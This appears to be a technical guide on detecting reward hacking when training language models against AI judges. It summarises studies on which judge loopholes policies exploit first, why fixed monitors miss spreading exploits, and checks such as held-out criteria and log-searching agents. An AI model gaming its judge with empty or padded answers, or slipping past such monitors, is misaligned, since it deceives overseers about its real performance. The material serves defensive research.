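Edited answers still look like answers. Some judges also accept responses that contain no solution at all, and a policy that finds one can stop solving problems. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a team can predict which known loophole a policy will exploit first. They calculate each pattern's *exposure*:

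exposure = N × p × f

A pattern's exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern with p = 4% and f = 30% has an exposure of 3.1. A second pattern with p = 0.3% and f = 90% has an exposure of 0.7. Testing the judge alone would make the second pattern look more dangerous, because it would measure f but not p.

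Lyu and colleagues measured f for 14 known types of empty answer on 471 mathematics problems, and p from 4,000 sampled answers. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the judge as the only reward. The policy exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The researchers also recorded predictions before training in ten further runs, and nine were right.

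A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a wrongly credited answer gets about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy ones. Teams should screen judges on the hardest prompts they plan to use.

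These predictions come from an artificial setting. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model showed any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning. In the three control runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited none within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which known loophole comes to dominate once a policy produces several, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary runs lead to exploitation.

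The screen can't find patterns missing from its list, and exposure predicts only the first exploit. In some runs a second pattern took over later, although its initial exposure was as low as 0.89. In two runs the researchers blocked the pattern that had taken over before, and the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run, so a team that patches a loophole should repeat the screen.

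For a combined reward, it makes sense to score the empty answers with the whole formula, since a gate on the tests may already reduce their reward to 0. It also makes sense to compare their reward with the policy's average on the same prompts, because GRPO reinforces only answers that score above the group's mean. In the one wrong prediction, for example, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the policy's answers in general, and the pattern never spread.

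Auditing the judges took about 12 hours on one NVIDIA L4 GPU, and the 4,000 samples amount to about 5% of the answers in one training run.

### Log every score separately

During training, the total reward is less informative than the separate scores because it can rise while performance gets worse. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, the total rose by more than a third while accuracy fell by almost two thirds. Suppose the pass rate on date-range requests falls from 0.60 to 0.50, while the average rubric score rises from 0.55 to 0.70 and the rescaled rating rises from 0.60 to 0.72. With equal weights, the total rises from 1.75 to 1.92.

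A part with a small weight can get worse without noticeably lowering the total. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the decline on avoidance criteria lowered the total by only about 0.2 points, while the gain on inclusion criteria raised it by about 13.

The log should record each score before any gate or rescaling, the result for each essential criterion, the answer length, and each score's share of the variance. These measurements should come from a fixed set of prompts, because training batches vary in difficulty. With 300 answers and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a 2-point fall between checkpoints means little by itself.

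Logging these numbers takes almost no extra work because the pipeline already computes them. But if the policy is fooling the judge, the judge's ratings will rise, and the plots won't show any fault that the reward doesn't measure.

### Keep some of the grading out of the reward

A team can detect such faults with criteria that the policy never trains on, such as the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The same judge scored answers against both those criteria and the detailed rubrics, so when one score rose and the other fell, the difference came from what the criteria required. For the date-range request, a held-out criterion might require the explanation to cover ranges that meet on the same day.

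Held-out criteria lose their value if the team keeps adjusting the reward until scores on them improve, so a team that expects several rounds of revision should save a second set for the final decision. The researchers did not count the scope and suitability criterion as part of their method, because it requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

The grader should come from a different model family than the training judge. The smaller medical policy lost 8.2 points of appropriateness according to a judge from the training judge's own family, but 28.1 according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of the physicians' criteria that the related judge passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed also grew, from 27.5% at the start to between 44% and 46% after training on the sum. A team can track this disagreement as a warning sign.

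A fixed pass mark won't carry over from one judge to another. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 54.1, although the two ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. It is more useful to compare a trained model's score with the untrained model's score from the same judge.

Some judgments should also come from a judge that has not seen the rubric. It compares the trained and untrained models' answers in both orders, and the team ignores verdicts that change with the order. An overall preference isn't enough, so the judge should also answer separate questions about padding, accuracy and relevance. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. But when it assessed padding separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers.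 Its overall preference apparently gave more weight to completeness than to the extra length. Separate questions let the team decide whether that completeness is worth the length.

Most of the decline in the medical runs came in the first 50 steps, so the first of these checks should happen by step 50. Checking 300 prompts every 50 steps, with both sets of criteria and comparisons in both orders, would take roughly 8,000 gradings over a 300-step run. Training uses about 20 times as many, though an outside judge may cost more per grading.

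These checks can miss rare failures. If none of 300 answers recommends a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so a medical team also needs prompts that are likely to provoke such mistakes. Experts should also read some of the answers, in case the AI judges share a weakness.

### The self-internalization gap

Grading every checkpoint with a panel of strong judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how much the policy's writing changes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The policy then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric and without it:

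Δ = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.85 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the difference is −0.25. Δ is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. It moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write similar answers without the rubric.

This is informative because the policy already writes answers that score much higher on the rubric when it can see the criteria. In the two weak-judge runs, the panel's average reward for these answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. The ordinary answers scored at least 0.32 lower throughout, so the gap measures them against a steady and much higher standard.

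Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both climb and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap was closest to 0 within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training. With the weak judge, nothing in the training judge's reward indicated that training should stop.

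Stopping at the right time had a modest benefit. In medical runs with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training judge's reward. Each configuration had one training run.

The gap doesn't measure anything the rubric omits, because the answers it uses as a standard follow the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap also doesn't measure whether code passes its tests. Calculating it at each checkpoint requires 3,000 new answers and access to the policy's token probabilities, but no judge calls.

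### Search the raw answers for hacking

Wang and colleagues built the CHERRL environment and an AI agent that searches training logs for reward hacking. The agent sees each step's prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus that the researchers added to the reward. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about which feature has changed, and measures how common that feature is at different steps. It then narrows down when the feature began to spread and reports that step with examples.

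They tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which hacking occurred. For comparison, they gave the logs to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and tried a simpler monitor that reads answers and their reasoning from 16 fixed steps.

| Detector | Runs in which it found hacking | Total error in the starting step |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 198 |
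| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 274 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 (three runs) |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 (three runs) |

The specialised agent was off by 20 steps on average. Of its 120 total steps of error, 82 came from the fixed layout, which spread so gradually that its start is hard to define. The agent did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, so the search procedure seems to help. The fixed monitor may have missed half the runs because a closing phrase or self-praise looks harmless until it appears in many answers.

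The test was easier than real use in two ways. Every run had one added bias and contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. The agent also had the complete log, including answers from long after the hacking began, whereas a live monitor would have to notice the change from only the steps so far. Wang and colleagues set no limit on the agent's tool calls, so a team would need to set its own.

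People should check what the agent reports before they stop a run. In a separate exercise, five of the researchers read 120 answers without knowing which step each came from, and rated how strongly each answer showed a given feature. On average, two readers gave the same rating 85% of the time, so people can confirm a suspected exploit fairly reliably once they know what to look for.

### Checklist for approving a reward

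The stopping conditions below are starting points based on these results, but none of the experiments tested them as rules. The team should write down its own limits before training, because stopping a run is harder once the reward is rising.

| When | Check | Do not start, or stop the run, if |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Score about 300 answers before and after single and paired edits. | Deleting the key content changes the reward no more than a paraphrase does, or damage plus an easy addition raises it. |
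| Before training | Score known empty answers with the full formula on hard prompts, and count how often the policy writes them. | The policy already writes a pattern that earns more than its average answer. |
| Before training | Set aside held-out criteria and choose a judge from another model family. | Someone has already tuned the reward on those criteria and no second set exists. |
| Throughout | Log each score, each essential criterion and answer length on fixed prompts. | The total rises while the test pass rate or an essential criterion falls by more than chance explains. |
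| By step 50, then every 50 steps | Have the outside judge mark the held-out criteria. | The policy scores clearly below the untrained model. |
| By step 50, then every 50 steps | Compare answers with the untrained model's, with and without the rubric. | Judges prefer the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it. |
| At each saved checkpoint | Measure the self-internalization gap. | It has not moved closer to 0 for 100 steps while the training reward keeps rising. Go back to the checkpoint where it was closest to 0. |
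| Every 100 steps | Search the raw answers for spreading features, and have people read the examples. | Readers confirm that high-scoring answers increasingly share a feature that doesn't help the user. |
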